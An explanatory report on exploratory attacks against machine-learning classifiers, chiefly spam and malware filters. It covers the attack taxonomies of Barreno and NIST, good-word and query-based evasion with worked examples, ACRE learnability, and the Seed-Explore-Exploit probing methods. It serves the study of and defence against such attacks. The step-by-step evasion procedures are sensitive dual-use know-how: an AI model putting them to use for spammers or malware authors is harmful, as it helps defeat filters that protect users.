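# Exploratory attacks on machine-learning models: probing a black box to evade it or change it

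## What an exploratory attack is

An exploratory attack targets a trained machine-learning model without interfering with its training. The attacker sends inputs to the deployed model and works out from its answers how it classifies them. The model is usually a black box, meaning that outsiders can see its answers but not its code, its weights (the numbers set by training) or its training data. An input sent to learn from the model's answer is called a probe, or query.

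The term dates from the mid-2000s, when designers of spam filters and intrusion detectors (systems that watch network traffic for break-ins) were turning to machine learning because expert-written rules often missed new kinds of attack. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) considered what an adversary could do to the learning system itself. Most later work still starts from their classification of attacks.

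### Features, scores and the decision boundary

Most of this research concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". Software first turns the email into a list of measured values called features. These might be a 1 for each vocabulary word that occurs in the message and a 0 for each word that doesn't. The classifier combines the features into a score and compares it with a threshold to choose the label. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, write the score as a function $g(x)$ of the feature list $x$. The label is "legitimate" when $g(x) < 0$ and "malicious" otherwise.

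An invented spam filter starts every message at a score of −1, adds 2 for "cheap" and 1.5 for "watch", and subtracts 2 for "meeting" and 1 for "invoice". A message with "cheap" and "watch" scores 2.5 and goes to the spam folder. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 0.5, which is still spam. Adding "invoice" too lowers it to −0.5, and the message reaches the inbox. That last change moves the message across the decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible inputs where the label changes. Altering an input so that a trained model misclassifies it is called evasion. Evading a spam filter by adding harmless words to spam is called a good-word attack.

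Real filters differ from this mainly in how they calculate the score. SpamBayes, a filter that the Berkeley researchers behind the 2006 paper attacked repeatedly, estimates how strongly each word indicates spam and combines the estimates with a statistical test. It then applies two thresholds, so it can also label a message "unsure".

### The taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues

The 2006 paper sorts attacks along three axes: influence, specificity and security violation. Exploratory attacks get their name from the influence axis. A causative attack changes what the model learns through some control over the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves the learning unchanged and tries to find out about its result by probing or offline analysis. Specificity is a continuous scale from targeted attacks, which concern one input or a handful, to indiscriminate ones, where any success will do.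 A security violation can be one of integrity, where hostile inputs pass as harmless, or of availability, where the system makes so many errors that it is useless to its owners. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added a kind that the original scheme had not captured, the privacy violation, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the model's answers.

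Most of the examples below are spam scenarios from *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010). The privacy column comes from Biggio and colleagues, who apply the scheme to a detector of malicious PDF files.

| | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Send harmless mail made of the words of a coming spam, so that the retrained filter lets the spam through | Mix ordinary words into spam, so that the retrained filter blocks normal mail | Plant malicious PDFs that bear one author's traits, then test whether other PDFs with those traits count as malware |
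| **Exploratory** | Reword a spam until it passes | Forge the victim's address as the sender of spam, so that bounces and angry replies bury the victim's inbox | Draw secrets out of the detector by sending it crafted PDFs |

The causative integrity attack depends on information that the filter's features leave out. A filter that records only which words occur cannot distinguish "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" from "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", so training it to accept the innocent sentence can lead it to accept the sales pitch too.

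For years there were few examples of exploratory availability attacks. Barreno and colleagues suspected in 2010 that anyone who wanted to paralyse a system without touching its training had easier ways to do it, though they did imagine an attacker flooding a filter with pictures that were slow to analyse. That idea has since become a research topic of its own. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "energy-latency" attacks, which increase a model's running time and power consumption and require only the ability to send it inputs.

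The 2010 paper also formalizes the difference between causative and exploratory attacks as two versions of a game. In the exploratory game, the defender chooses a learning procedure $H$, and the attacker chooses a procedure $A_E$ for producing the inputs on which the classifier will be evaluated. Training data $X$ then come from a source the attacker cannot influence, and training yields the classifier $f = H(X)$. The attacker's procedure uses whatever it can find out about $X$ and $f$ to produce a set $E$ of inputs $x$ with true labels $y$. The defender's loss is the sum of $C(x, f(x), y)$ over $E$, where $C$ is the cost of giving input $x$ the label $f(x)$ when the true label is $y$. The causative game adds a procedure $A_T$ with which the attacker also shapes the training data, and so influences $f$. An exploratory attacker can only look for inputs on which $f$ errs. If $A_E$ can submit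 inputs to $f$ and get labels back, the paper calls the attack a probing attack. It adds that an attacker who knows enough about the data and the algorithm may find damaging inputs without probing.

### Two uses of the word

The 2006 and 2010 definitions differ slightly. In the 2006 definition, an exploratory attacker wants to discover information. The 2010 definition covers attacks that "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training", which includes evasion even if the attacker discovered nothing beforehand. Later authors have used both definitions.

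Biggio and colleagues use the word broadly, for any attack that targets the classification phase. So, for the most part, do Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning. Their threat model counts attacks at prediction time as exploratory, whether the attacker forces a wrong output or only gathers evidence about the model. (Their introduction is less consistent: there "exploratory" covers the forcing of outputs, and the extraction of a model is an "oracle" attack.)

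Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, use "exploratory" narrowly. They list evasion, poisoning (corrupting the training data) and exploratory attacks as three separate categories, and define exploratory attacks as attempts to learn as much as possible about the algorithm and the training data. They include model extraction, which is rebuilding the model from its answers, and membership inference, which is finding out whether a given record was in the training data. Fazelnia, Khokhlov and Mirakhorli (2022), in *Attacks, Defenses, and Tools*, use the same three categories.

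In an example from Biggio and colleagues, an attacker sends a malware detector a series of candidate PDFs, learns which attributes trigger it, and redesigns a malicious file to avoid them. This is one exploratory integrity attack in the broad use of the term, but an exploratory attack followed by an evasion attack in the narrow use. The narrow use has the advantage of separating learning from exploiting, but its proponents do not always keep the two apart. The chapter on exploratory attacks in Chakraborty and colleagues opens by describing inputs crafted so that the model accepts them as legitimate, which is evasion on their own list.

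The rest of this report uses a restricted form of the broad meaning, in which an exploratory attack queries a trained, deployed model to learn how it behaves and does not interfere with its training. Evading the model is one way an attacker can use the answers.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues does not use "exploratory" as a category, and its glossary has no entry for the word. It divides attacks by the stage at which they occur. Poisoning attacks occur during training and include most of what the older scheme calls causative attacks, while evasion and privacy attacks occur during deployment. The taxonomy classes model extraction as a privacy attack, since researchers in this field tend to use "privacy" for the secrecy of the model as well as that of personal data.

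NIST uses a list of six attacker capabilities instead of the influence axis. Training data control and testing data control let an attacker insert or modify inputs at those stages, and "label limit" means that the attacker cannot choose the labels of training samples. Query access lets an attacker submit inputs and receive predictions, as any customer of a hosted prediction service can. Model control is control over the model's parameters, and source code control lets an attacker modify the learning algorithm's code, including third-party libraries. A prober has query access, and an evader also has testing data control, at least over the inputs they submit.

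### What the attacker knows, and what an answer is worth

Most attackers start with some knowledge of their target. Biggio and colleagues list five things an attacker may know in whole or in part: the training data, how real objects are converted into features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and the deployed classifier's outputs for some inputs. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge, black-box if the attacker has little or none, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between. Security researchers commonly assume that the attacker knows at least the algorithm and the features, because a good defence should still work if those facts leak. Experiments that make this assumption probably overstate what a real outsider could achieve with the same number of probes.

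Barreno and colleagues argued in 2006 that an attacker who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes, while one who has no idea what kind of boundary the system uses may need a number proportional to the size of the input space. If the invented filter is enlarged to 20 words, there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible combinations of words. But an attacker who knows that the filter adds up word weights has only 21 numbers to find. If the filter reports its scores, the attacker can find them with 21 messages, an empty one for the starting value and one for each word.

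An exploratory attack therefore depends heavily on the feedback the attacker receives. If adding "meeting" to a spam message lowers its score from 2.5 to 0.5, the attacker learns that the word helps and by how much. A label would have stayed at "spam" and shown no progress. NIST accordingly separates score-based attacks from the more restricted decision-based ones, in which the attacker receives only labels. Many deployed systems don't return even a label, so the attacker has to infer it from a side effect, such as a "Request denied" message, a bounced email, or a test email that reaches one inbox but not another. According to Barreno and colleagues, whether an evasion attempt is feasible depends partly on whether any such feedback exists.

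Whether the attacker can choose the inputs also matters. Chakraborty and colleagues distinguish an adaptive black-box attacker, who chooses each query based on earlier answers, from a strict one, who can collect pairs of inputs and outputs but cannot vary the inputs to see how the outputs change. They compare these to chosen-plaintext and known-plaintext attacks on ciphers, respectively. This report uses "probing" only for what the adaptive attacker does.

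An attacker's query budget is the number of probes they can make. Prediction services may charge for each query or cap the rate, and every probe risks exposing the attacker. The 2006 paper suggested watching for a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary, where a systematic attacker would do most of their probing, and the 2010 paper warned that a large volume of queries can itself look anomalous. Vassilev and colleagues consider reducing the number of queries the main difficulty in black-box evasion, and they report that recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000.

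### Query access and write access

An attacker who has learned where a model errs can use that knowledge to evade the model or to change it, and the two require very different access. Evasion requires only the access that every user has. A spammer sends an email or a malware author submits a file, and the system processes it like any other.

Evasion may not even take much knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 of them as adversarial. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring instead of the mathematical optimisation of a laboratory attack. The case does not show whether they had probed the detector first, but it makes it hard to argue that evasion in practice depends on sophisticated probing.

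Changing a model requires write access, which is the ability to alter the stored model, its weights in memory, or the code that uses its output. Changing a deployed model or its code without permission is tampering. Querying the model is not tampering, however many queries are sent, because queries don't overwrite anything in the system. Papernot and colleagues state that exploratory attacks do not tamper with the model, even when the attacker is white-box, which they define as able to read a deployed model's internals but not modify them. Probing can still help someone who obtains write access by other means choose which change to make.

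Papernot and colleagues use the term logic corruption for attacks that alter the learning algorithm itself. They class it as an attack on training and say that such an attacker is very hard to defend against because they in effect control the model. In the notation of the game, logic corruption replaces $H$, poisoning distorts $X$, and an exploratory attack affects neither. The attacker cannot edit $f$ directly after training in either version of the game.

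NIST's vocabulary comes closer but still leaves a gap. Source code control resembles logic corruption. Model control covers the parameters, but the examples are hidden triggers planted in a model and malicious updates in federated learning (in which many participants train one model jointly), and the glossary ties the resulting attack, model poisoning, to the training stage. The taxonomy leaves attacks on the platform that runs a model to conventional computer security. Neither adversarial machine learning nor computer security clearly covers someone who breaks into a server and rewrites the weights of a running classifier.

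The distinction between probing a model and changing it is also less clear when a deployed model keeps learning. Many spam filters retrain on the mail they receive, and Papernot and colleagues note that attackers have commonly exploited this in spam and intrusion detection, gradually shifting a model through ordinary inputs. A probe sent to such a system may also become a training example, so one message can be both exploratory and causative. The sender still has no write access and can influence the classifier only as far as the learning procedure, which the defender chooses, responds to what they send.

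## Probing spam filters, and how many queries evasion takes

In 2002 Paul Graham, an early advocate of statistical spam filters, argued that spammers could not defeat them by padding messages with innocent words. The words that help a spam most are the ones that appear unusually often in the recipient's legitimate mail, such as friends' names or terms from their work. These words differ between recipients, and Graham thought spammers had no way to discover them.

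Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes a 2004 experiment to find words that would get spam past POPFile, a Bayesian filter like SpamBayes. He added random words to a short spam and sent it many times. Without feedback the attack failed, and only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. He then put a web bug in each message, a remote image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the sender's server, to learn which messages had arrived. Whenever one arrived, he trained a second Bayesian filter on its added words. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam past POPFile. He considered the attack impractical, and recipients could stop it by turning off remote images.

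A member of a Python mailing list suggested that Graham-Cumming could have done without the 10,000 messages by taking words from his own web pages and public posts. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tested this too. Around 40% of the uncommon words he found near his email address on the web were "pure ham" (ham is legitimate mail), so some of the vocabulary that Graham had thought private was public. The method worked less well than probing, but it needed no feedback.

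### Good-word attacks with and without feedback

Graham-Cumming's probing relied on luck. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek pointed out that an attacker who adds random groups of words learns very little if the filter blocks every message. They designed more informative probes and measured how many words and queries each kind of attack needed.

Lowd and Meek attacked two filters that add up word weights. A naive Bayes filter sets each word's weight separately, from how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. A maximum entropy (maxent) filter adjusts all the weights together to best predict the labels. They trained both filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, with almost 290,000 features, and set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. They attributed this high rate partly to users' labelling errors,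 and found the filters more vulnerable when they briefly tried 5%.

To compare the filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. Adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through.

Lowd and Meek tried three ways of choosing words without feedback. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Words common in ordinary English worked, but the attacker needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. With words common in ordinary English but rare in spam, the attacker needed far fewer, 112 against naive Bayes and 149 against maxent. Those figures hold only if the attacker compares spam with the right collection of English text. The best collection against naive Bayes was the worst against maxent, and vice versa. With the wrong one, the attacker needed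 257 words against naive Bayes and 735 against maxent.

Published results on random words do not all agree. Wittel and Wu reported in 2004 that adding 100 random words got spam past SpamBayes but not past another filter, CRM-114. Graham-Cumming notes that critics objected that Wittel and Wu's test messages had minimal headers, since most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers.

An attacker with feedback sends test messages to an account behind the filter and sees which ones it blocks. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts with one legitimate message and one spam, and makes the legitimate message more like the spam, a word at a time, until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word, and one is barely spam while the other is barely legitimate. Their "First-N" attack adds each dictionary word in turn to the barely-spam message and records the words that get it through,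 stopping at $n$ words. Their "Best-N" attack looks for the strongest good words by also collecting spammy words, adding one of these to the barely-spam message, and testing which good words can outweigh it.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: queries | Maxent: words needed | Maxent: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best list without feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
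| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maxent filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter, missing 31% less spam, but it was easier to beat with feedback. Its most negative word weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so an attacker who found its strongest words by probing needed very few of them. An attacker without feedback could not identify those words. When Lowd and Meek trained another maxent filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

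Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on how much spam they would help deliver. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

### A filter small enough to work by hand

A hypothetical filter gives "free" a weight of 3, "winner" 2, "click" 1, "table" 0, "thanks" −1 and "meeting" −2. It blocks any message whose weights total more than 3. A spammer who wants to send "free winner click" sees only whether each message passes, and can proceed as follows.

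| Query | Message | Total (hidden from the spammer) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free winner click | 6 | blocked |
| 2 | free winner | 5 | blocked |
| 3 | free | 3 | passed |
| 4 | free winner table | 5 | blocked |
| 5 | free winner thanks | 4 | blocked |
| 6 | free winner meeting | 3 | passed |
| 7 | free click | 4 | blocked |
| 8 | free click table | 4 | blocked |
| 9 | free click thanks | 3 | passed |
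| 10 | free winner click thanks meeting | 3 | passed |

With queries 2 and 3, the spammer finds a blocked message and a passing one that differ by one word. The spammer then tests the three candidate words on the blocked message, "free winner", and identifies only "meeting" as a good word. "Thanks" is also a good word, but it lowers the score by only 1 and "free winner" is 2 above the threshold, so the label stays the same. "Thanks" would change the label of "free click", which is only 1 above the threshold. No single candidate word would have changed the label of the original message, which is 3 above the threshold.

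The spammer cannot see these distances, but the order in which they remove words affects them. Removing "winner" before "click" would have led straight to "free click" as the probe message. That message would have revealed both good words, and the attack would have taken seven queries instead of ten.

A probe message close to the threshold has the drawback that weak good words can change its label as well as strong ones. With "free winner" as the probe message, only the strongest word changes the label. The Best-N attack therefore adds a spammy word to the probe message so that only the stronger good words can change its label.

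### ACRE learnability

Lowd and Meek's other 2005 paper, *Adversarial Learning*, studies how many queries an attacker needs in general. They called this problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). The attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it lets through, and can ask for the label of any other input. Since the attacker already has an input that gets through, the difficulty lies in finding one that also does what the attacker wants.

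The paper expresses this with an adversarial cost function. Let $x^a$ be the attacker's ideal input, such as the email with the best sales pitch. A linear cost function charges for every departure from it:

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest $a(x)$ among inputs the classifier passes.

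Suppose that adding or removing any word costs 1 in the example filter. The minimal adversarial cost of sending "free winner click" is then 1, because the spammer can drop "free" and send "winner click", which scores 3. If removing a word of the sales pitch costs 5 and adding a word still costs 1, the minimum is 2, and the spammer reaches it by adding "thanks" and "meeting".

A set of classifiers is ACRE learnable under a set of cost functions if one algorithm can find a passing input of minimal cost for every pairing of a classifier with a cost function, using a polynomial number of queries. Polynomial here means that the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and the lengths needed to write down the classifier and the two starting inputs. If the algorithm guarantees only a cost within a factor $k$ of the minimum, the set is ACRE $k$-learnable.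 For some classifiers, the attacker has no efficient method. For example, if a classifier passes only two inputs and the attacker starts with the higher-cost one, they can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search.

Linear classifiers are much easier to attack. Lowd and Meek's method begins with a sign witness, a pair of inputs that differ in one feature and get different labels. If a filter blocks "free winner" but passes "free", the pair is a sign witness for "winner", and the weight of "winner" must be positive. To find a sign witness, the attacker takes a blocked input and a passing one, and changes one feature at a time until the first matches the second. The label must flip at some step, so the search takes at most one query per feature.

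If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can go on to estimate every weight:

1. Adjust the witness feature by repeated halving until the input is just on the passing side of the boundary.
2. Move that feature one unit further from the boundary. Taking its weight as the unit of measurement, the input's score is now about 1 below the threshold.
3. Run a line search on each of the other features. Change its value in growing steps until the label flips, then halve the interval repeatedly to find where the flip occurs. A feature that has to move 4 units to make up a score of 1 has a weight of one quarter.

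Once the attacker knows the weights, they return to the ideal input and change only the feature with the largest ratio of weight to cost. Each unit of change to a feature shifts a linear classifier's score by the same amount, so spreading the changes over several features can't lower the total cost. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, this finds a passing input whose cost is within a factor $1 + \varepsilon$ of the minimum. Linear classifiers with continuous features are therefore ACRE $(1+\varepsilon)$-learnable under linear costs.

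Spam filters usually record only whether a word is present, so the attacker can't run a line search. A word with a tiny weight affects the label only if some combination of other words brings the total almost exactly to the threshold. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method for doing it.

The attacker can do without this information. If every change has the same cost, they can start from the passing message and repeatedly undo a change, or replace two changes with one, as long as the message still passes. When no such step is left, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most helpful change would have to help more than the two least helpful changes in the current message combined, so the attacker could still replace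 those two with it. Linear classifiers with Boolean (yes-or-no) features are therefore ACRE 2-learnable under uniform costs.

Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version of this algorithm on the same kinds of filter, running it 1,000 times for each filter and word list. More than half the runs came within 17% of the minimal cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. But the algorithm needed far more queries than the First-N attack. With a list of 23,000 words, the median run took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maxent, and the longest took almost 6.5 million. With a list of the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maxent runs in which the attacker never found a sign witness.

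### From linear to convex-inducing classifiers

Later work extended the theory to other classifiers. *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers* (Xiao, Stibor and Eckert, 2012) gave an efficient approximate method for evading linear classifiers with more than two classes. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) covered a broader family, classifiers that divide the space of inputs into two parts, at least one of which is convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The family includes linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere and flag everything outside.

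The easiest case for the attacker is the one in which the blocked inputs form a convex set and the cost is linear. Suppose there are $D$ features and the attacker wants to know whether a budget $C$ is enough. They send $2D$ probes, each of which spends the whole budget on raising or lowering one feature of the ideal input. If the classifier blocks all of them, convexity implies that it blocks every input of cost $C$ or less. If it passes one, the attacker has a passing input of cost $C$. They then repeat the test with a larger or smaller budget. If $C^+$ is a cost known to be too low at the start and $C^-$ one known to be enough, the number of rounds is

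$$L_\varepsilon = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\log_2 (C^-/C^+)}{\log_2 (1+\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

and the search takes at most $2D \cdot L_\varepsilon$ queries. With 100 features, a minimal cost somewhere between 1 and 100, and a tolerance of 10%, $L_\varepsilon$ is 6 and the limit is 1,200 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a refined search whose query count grows as $L_\varepsilon + \sqrt{L_\varepsilon}\,D$, and they prove that no algorithm can guarantee success with fewer than the larger of $D$ and $L_\varepsilon$, here 100.

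The other cases are worse for the attacker. If the passing inputs form the convex set, the one closest to the ideal may differ from it in more than one feature. The best method in the paper uses random sampling and needs on the order of $D^5$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in the number of features $D$, but for 100 features $D^5$ is ten billion.

The way of measuring cost matters just as much. Suppose the blocked set is convex, as in the easy case, but cost is the straight-line distance from the ideal input instead of the sum of the changes. Any algorithm then needs at least

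$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2 - 1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries in the worst case. For 100 features and a tolerance of 10%, this is more than $10^{37}$. An attacker who will accept slightly more than ten times the minimal cost can still use the cheap search with 200 directions. The enormous number is the price of coming within 10% of the minimum.

### Why evasion can take fewer queries than reconstruction

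At any point in an attack, many classifiers are consistent with the answers seen so far. To reconstruct the target, the attacker must keep querying until the remaining candidates agree almost everywhere. To evade it, the attacker needs only one low-cost input that all the remaining candidates would let through, even if they disagree about other inputs. Nelson and colleagues cite a proof that reconstructing a general convex set takes a number of queries exponential in the number of features, though near-optimal evasion under linear costs does not take exponentially many.

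In the worked filter, all ten results would have been the same if "table" had a weight of 3 instead of 0. The spammer therefore doesn't know whether "table" is neutral or as suspicious as "free", but doesn't need to know this to evade the filter.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, appear to contradict this. They proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a type of classifier from data, an attacker can efficiently learn a copy to any desired accuracy, whether or not the classifier is convex-inducing. The two results use different measures of success. Vorobeychik and Li measure the copy's average error on inputs drawn from the same source as the defender's data. A copy can be nearly perfect by that measure and still misclassify the unusual messages an evader would construct.

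### Hidden features, costly queries and changing filters

The theory assumes that the attacker knows the features, can query any combination of their values, and faces a filter that doesn't change. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may have none of these advantages. For example, a spammer has to send actual emails, and it is generally difficult to turn a chosen list of feature values into an email.

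Hiding features is only a partial defence. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, the attack usually worked even though the attacker could add or remove only the 23,000 dictionary words among the filter's 290,000 features. Most failures came at the start, when features outside the body of the email determined the label and no change of wording could produce a sign witness. Lowd and Meek expected that a different pair of starting messages would probably work in those cases.

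Cutting off feedback would stop probing altogether. Graham-Cumming considered this trivial to do by suppressing bounce messages, error codes and web bugs. It works well for a personal filter like the one he attacked, but less well for a large email provider, because a spammer can open an account there and check the inbox. Lowd and Meek assume spammers can do this, as do Nelson and colleagues. The provider can still make queries harder to make, or watch for probing.

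Another possible defence is to make the filter's decisions partly random, but Lowd and Meek were sceptical. Their algorithms would fail against a filter that sometimes gave the wrong label, but an attacker could repeat each query and average the answers. Adding noise only near the boundary would let the attacker detect when they were close to it. In either case, the filter would make more mistakes on ordinary mail.

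Vorobeychik and Li analysed a more promising version, in which the defender trains two classifiers and picks one at random for each input. If the defender uses one of them with probability $p$ and the two disagree on a fraction $\Delta$ of inputs, the attacker's best copy has an error rate of $\Delta \min(p, 1-p)$. The attacker copies whichever classifier the defender uses more often, and is wrong when the defender uses the other and the two disagree. Suppose the classifiers have error rates of 6% and 4% and disagree on 8% of inputs. Using each half the time gives the attacker an error rate of 4%, but the defender's error rate is then 5%, compared with 4% for the better classifier alone.

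In the basic model, the best policy is nearly always either to randomise evenly between the two classifiers or to use only the better one. In the model of the attacks that follow the copying, the even mix suits targeted attacks, but not randomising is typically best against indiscriminate ones.

In their experiments on email from the company Enron, they trained two classifiers on separate halves of the features and switched between them at random. This made copying less accurate, but the advantage faded as the defender used more training data, because two accurate classifiers agree on most inputs. Attackers may also adapt to randomisation. In *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers*, Gnecco-Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2023) argue that existing attacks suit such mixtures badly, and they offer a new one with theoretical guarantees for two-class linear classifiers. A mixture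 that resists the older attacks may therefore be less robust than it looks.

Frequent retraining was the only defense that Lowd and Meek found effective. They added words from a list of 1,000 good words to each spam message until it passed the filter or they had added 100. This got 63% or 87% of previously blocked spam past naive Bayes, depending on which attack had supplied the list, and more than 99% past maxent. They then retrained the filters with extra copies of 5,000 messages, after adding good words to the spam among them in the same way. Against the same attacks on new messages, the retrained filters blocked at least 99.8% as much spam as the original filters had blocked before any attack.

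This result probably overstates how well the defence works. Lowd and Meek chose the number of extra copies based on its performance on the test messages. More importantly, their attacker kept using the old word list, which the First-N attack had found in a few thousand queries, and did not probe the retrained filter for a new one. Retraining therefore forces the spammer to repeat those queries each time, and it works if the filter can retrain faster than the spammer can probe.

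It also lets the spammer influence the filter. Graham-Cumming tested this on a filter that retrained itself on every message, using its own verdicts as labels. He sent it 341,700 spams, each with a single made-up word as its body, to dilute the evidence against real spam words. The share of real spam that the filter caught fell from 99.8% to just under 97%, which let about 100 more messages through. Lowd and Meek left open how useful an attacker's knowledge of today's filter would be tomorrow. Nelson and colleagues left open whether near-optimal evasion is feasible at all against a filter that learns from the queries.

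## The seed, explore, exploit experiments on ten data sets

Lowd and Meek's spammer has a particular message to deliver and measures success by how little of it has to change, the minimal adversarial cost. The attacker in Sethi and Kantardzic's *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) will take any input the classifier accepts, and wants thousands of them, varied enough that the defender can't block them with a short list. In the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues, this is an indiscriminate exploratory integrity attack.

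The paper, published in *Neurocomputing* in 2018, describes two general-purpose methods. After 1,000 probes, each method got an average of more than 90% of its attack inputs past linear classifiers across ten data sets. The experiments did not test how many random inputs would have passed anyway or whether the successful inputs correspond to anything an attacker could send, and how impressive the result is depends on both.

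### The attacker and the three phases

Sethi and Kantardzic call their framework Seed-Explore-Exploit. The attacker knows the number, type and range of the features, but not the classifier's type, parameters or training data. They see only whether the classifier accepts or rejects each input.

In the seed phase, the attacker finds an input that the classifier accepts. A spammer could take one from their own inbox, but in the experiments the attacker tried random points. In the explore phase, the attacker uses 1,000 probes to learn which parts of the input space the classifier accepts. In the exploit phase, they produce 2,000 attack inputs without further feedback from the classifier.

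An attacker could get a high success rate by sending one accepted input 2,000 times, but the defender would soon add that input to a blacklist, a stored list of known attacks. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore want attack sets that are diverse as well as accurate, and their two methods balance these goals differently.

### Anchor Points

Anchor Points is meant for an attacker who can make few probes and wants quick results. The attacker starts with one point that the classifier accepts. For each probe, the attacker picks one of the points accepted so far, adds random noise to its features and submits the result. If the classifier accepts the new point, the attacker keeps it as another anchor point.

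The amount of noise depends on how well the search is going:

$$R = (R_{max} - R_{min}) \times \frac{\text{probes accepted}}{\text{probes made}} + R_{min}$$

The experiments scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and let $R$ range from 0.1 to 0.5. An attacker who has had 60 of 100 probes accepted therefore uses $R = 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.34$. $R$ rises towards 0.5 when the classifier accepts nearly everything, which widens the search, and falls towards 0.1 when it rejects nearly everything, which keeps the probes near points known to pass. Sethi and Kantardzic call $R$ a radius, but it is the standard deviation of the noise, so some probes land further away than $R$.

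To make an attack input, the attacker takes two anchor points, adds a little noise to each (a standard deviation of 0.1) and mixes them:

$$x = \lambda x_A + (1 - \lambda)\,x_B$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Mixing (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) with $\lambda = 0.25$ gives (0.5, 0.7), a point three quarters of the way from the first to the second.

A linear classifier accepts a convex region, so if both noisy points are inside it, every mixture of them is too. Other classifiers may accept several separate regions, and a mixture of two accepted points can then land in the rejected space between them.

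### Reverse Engineering

The Reverse Engineering method selects its probes more carefully. It needs one accepted and one rejected point to start, and it is designed to probe near the decision boundary, where the answers are most informative.

For each probe, the attacker picks an accepted point $x_L$ and a rejected point $x_M$ and finds the midpoint between them. The boundary crosses the line between the two points somewhere, so the midpoint is a reasonable guess at its location. The attacker then steps sideways, at right angles to that line, so that the probes spread out along the boundary. To get a sideways direction, they draw a random vector $r$ and subtract the part of it that runs along the line $d = x_L - x_M$:

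$$r' = r - \frac{r \cdot d}{d \cdot d}\,d$$

Suppose the accepted point is (0.2, 0.2), the rejected point is (0.8, 0.6) and the random vector is (1, 0). Then:

1. The midpoint is (0.5, 0.4), and $d$ is (−0.6, −0.4).
2. Since $r \cdot d = -0.6$ and $d \cdot d = 0.52$, the sideways vector $r'$ is about (0.308, −0.462).
3. The attacker picks a random length for the step, between 0 and 0.25 in the experiments. If it is 0.1, the step becomes about (0.055, −0.083).
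4. Adding the step to the midpoint gives the probe, about (0.555, 0.317).

The classifier's answer puts the new point in the accepted or the rejected group, and later pairs can include it.

After 1,000 probes, the attacker trains a surrogate model on all the answers. The surrogate was always a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. The attacker then runs the Anchor Points search against the surrogate, which uses no probes, and produces attack inputs from the result. Because the attacker can check each input on the surrogate before sending it, this method uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, five times that of Anchor Points on its own.

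### Measuring success and diversity

The effective attack rate is the share of attack inputs that the target accepts. If $A$ is the attack set and $C$ the target classifier, it is

$$\text{EAR} = \frac{|\{x \in A : C(x) = \text{Legitimate}\}|}{|A|}$$

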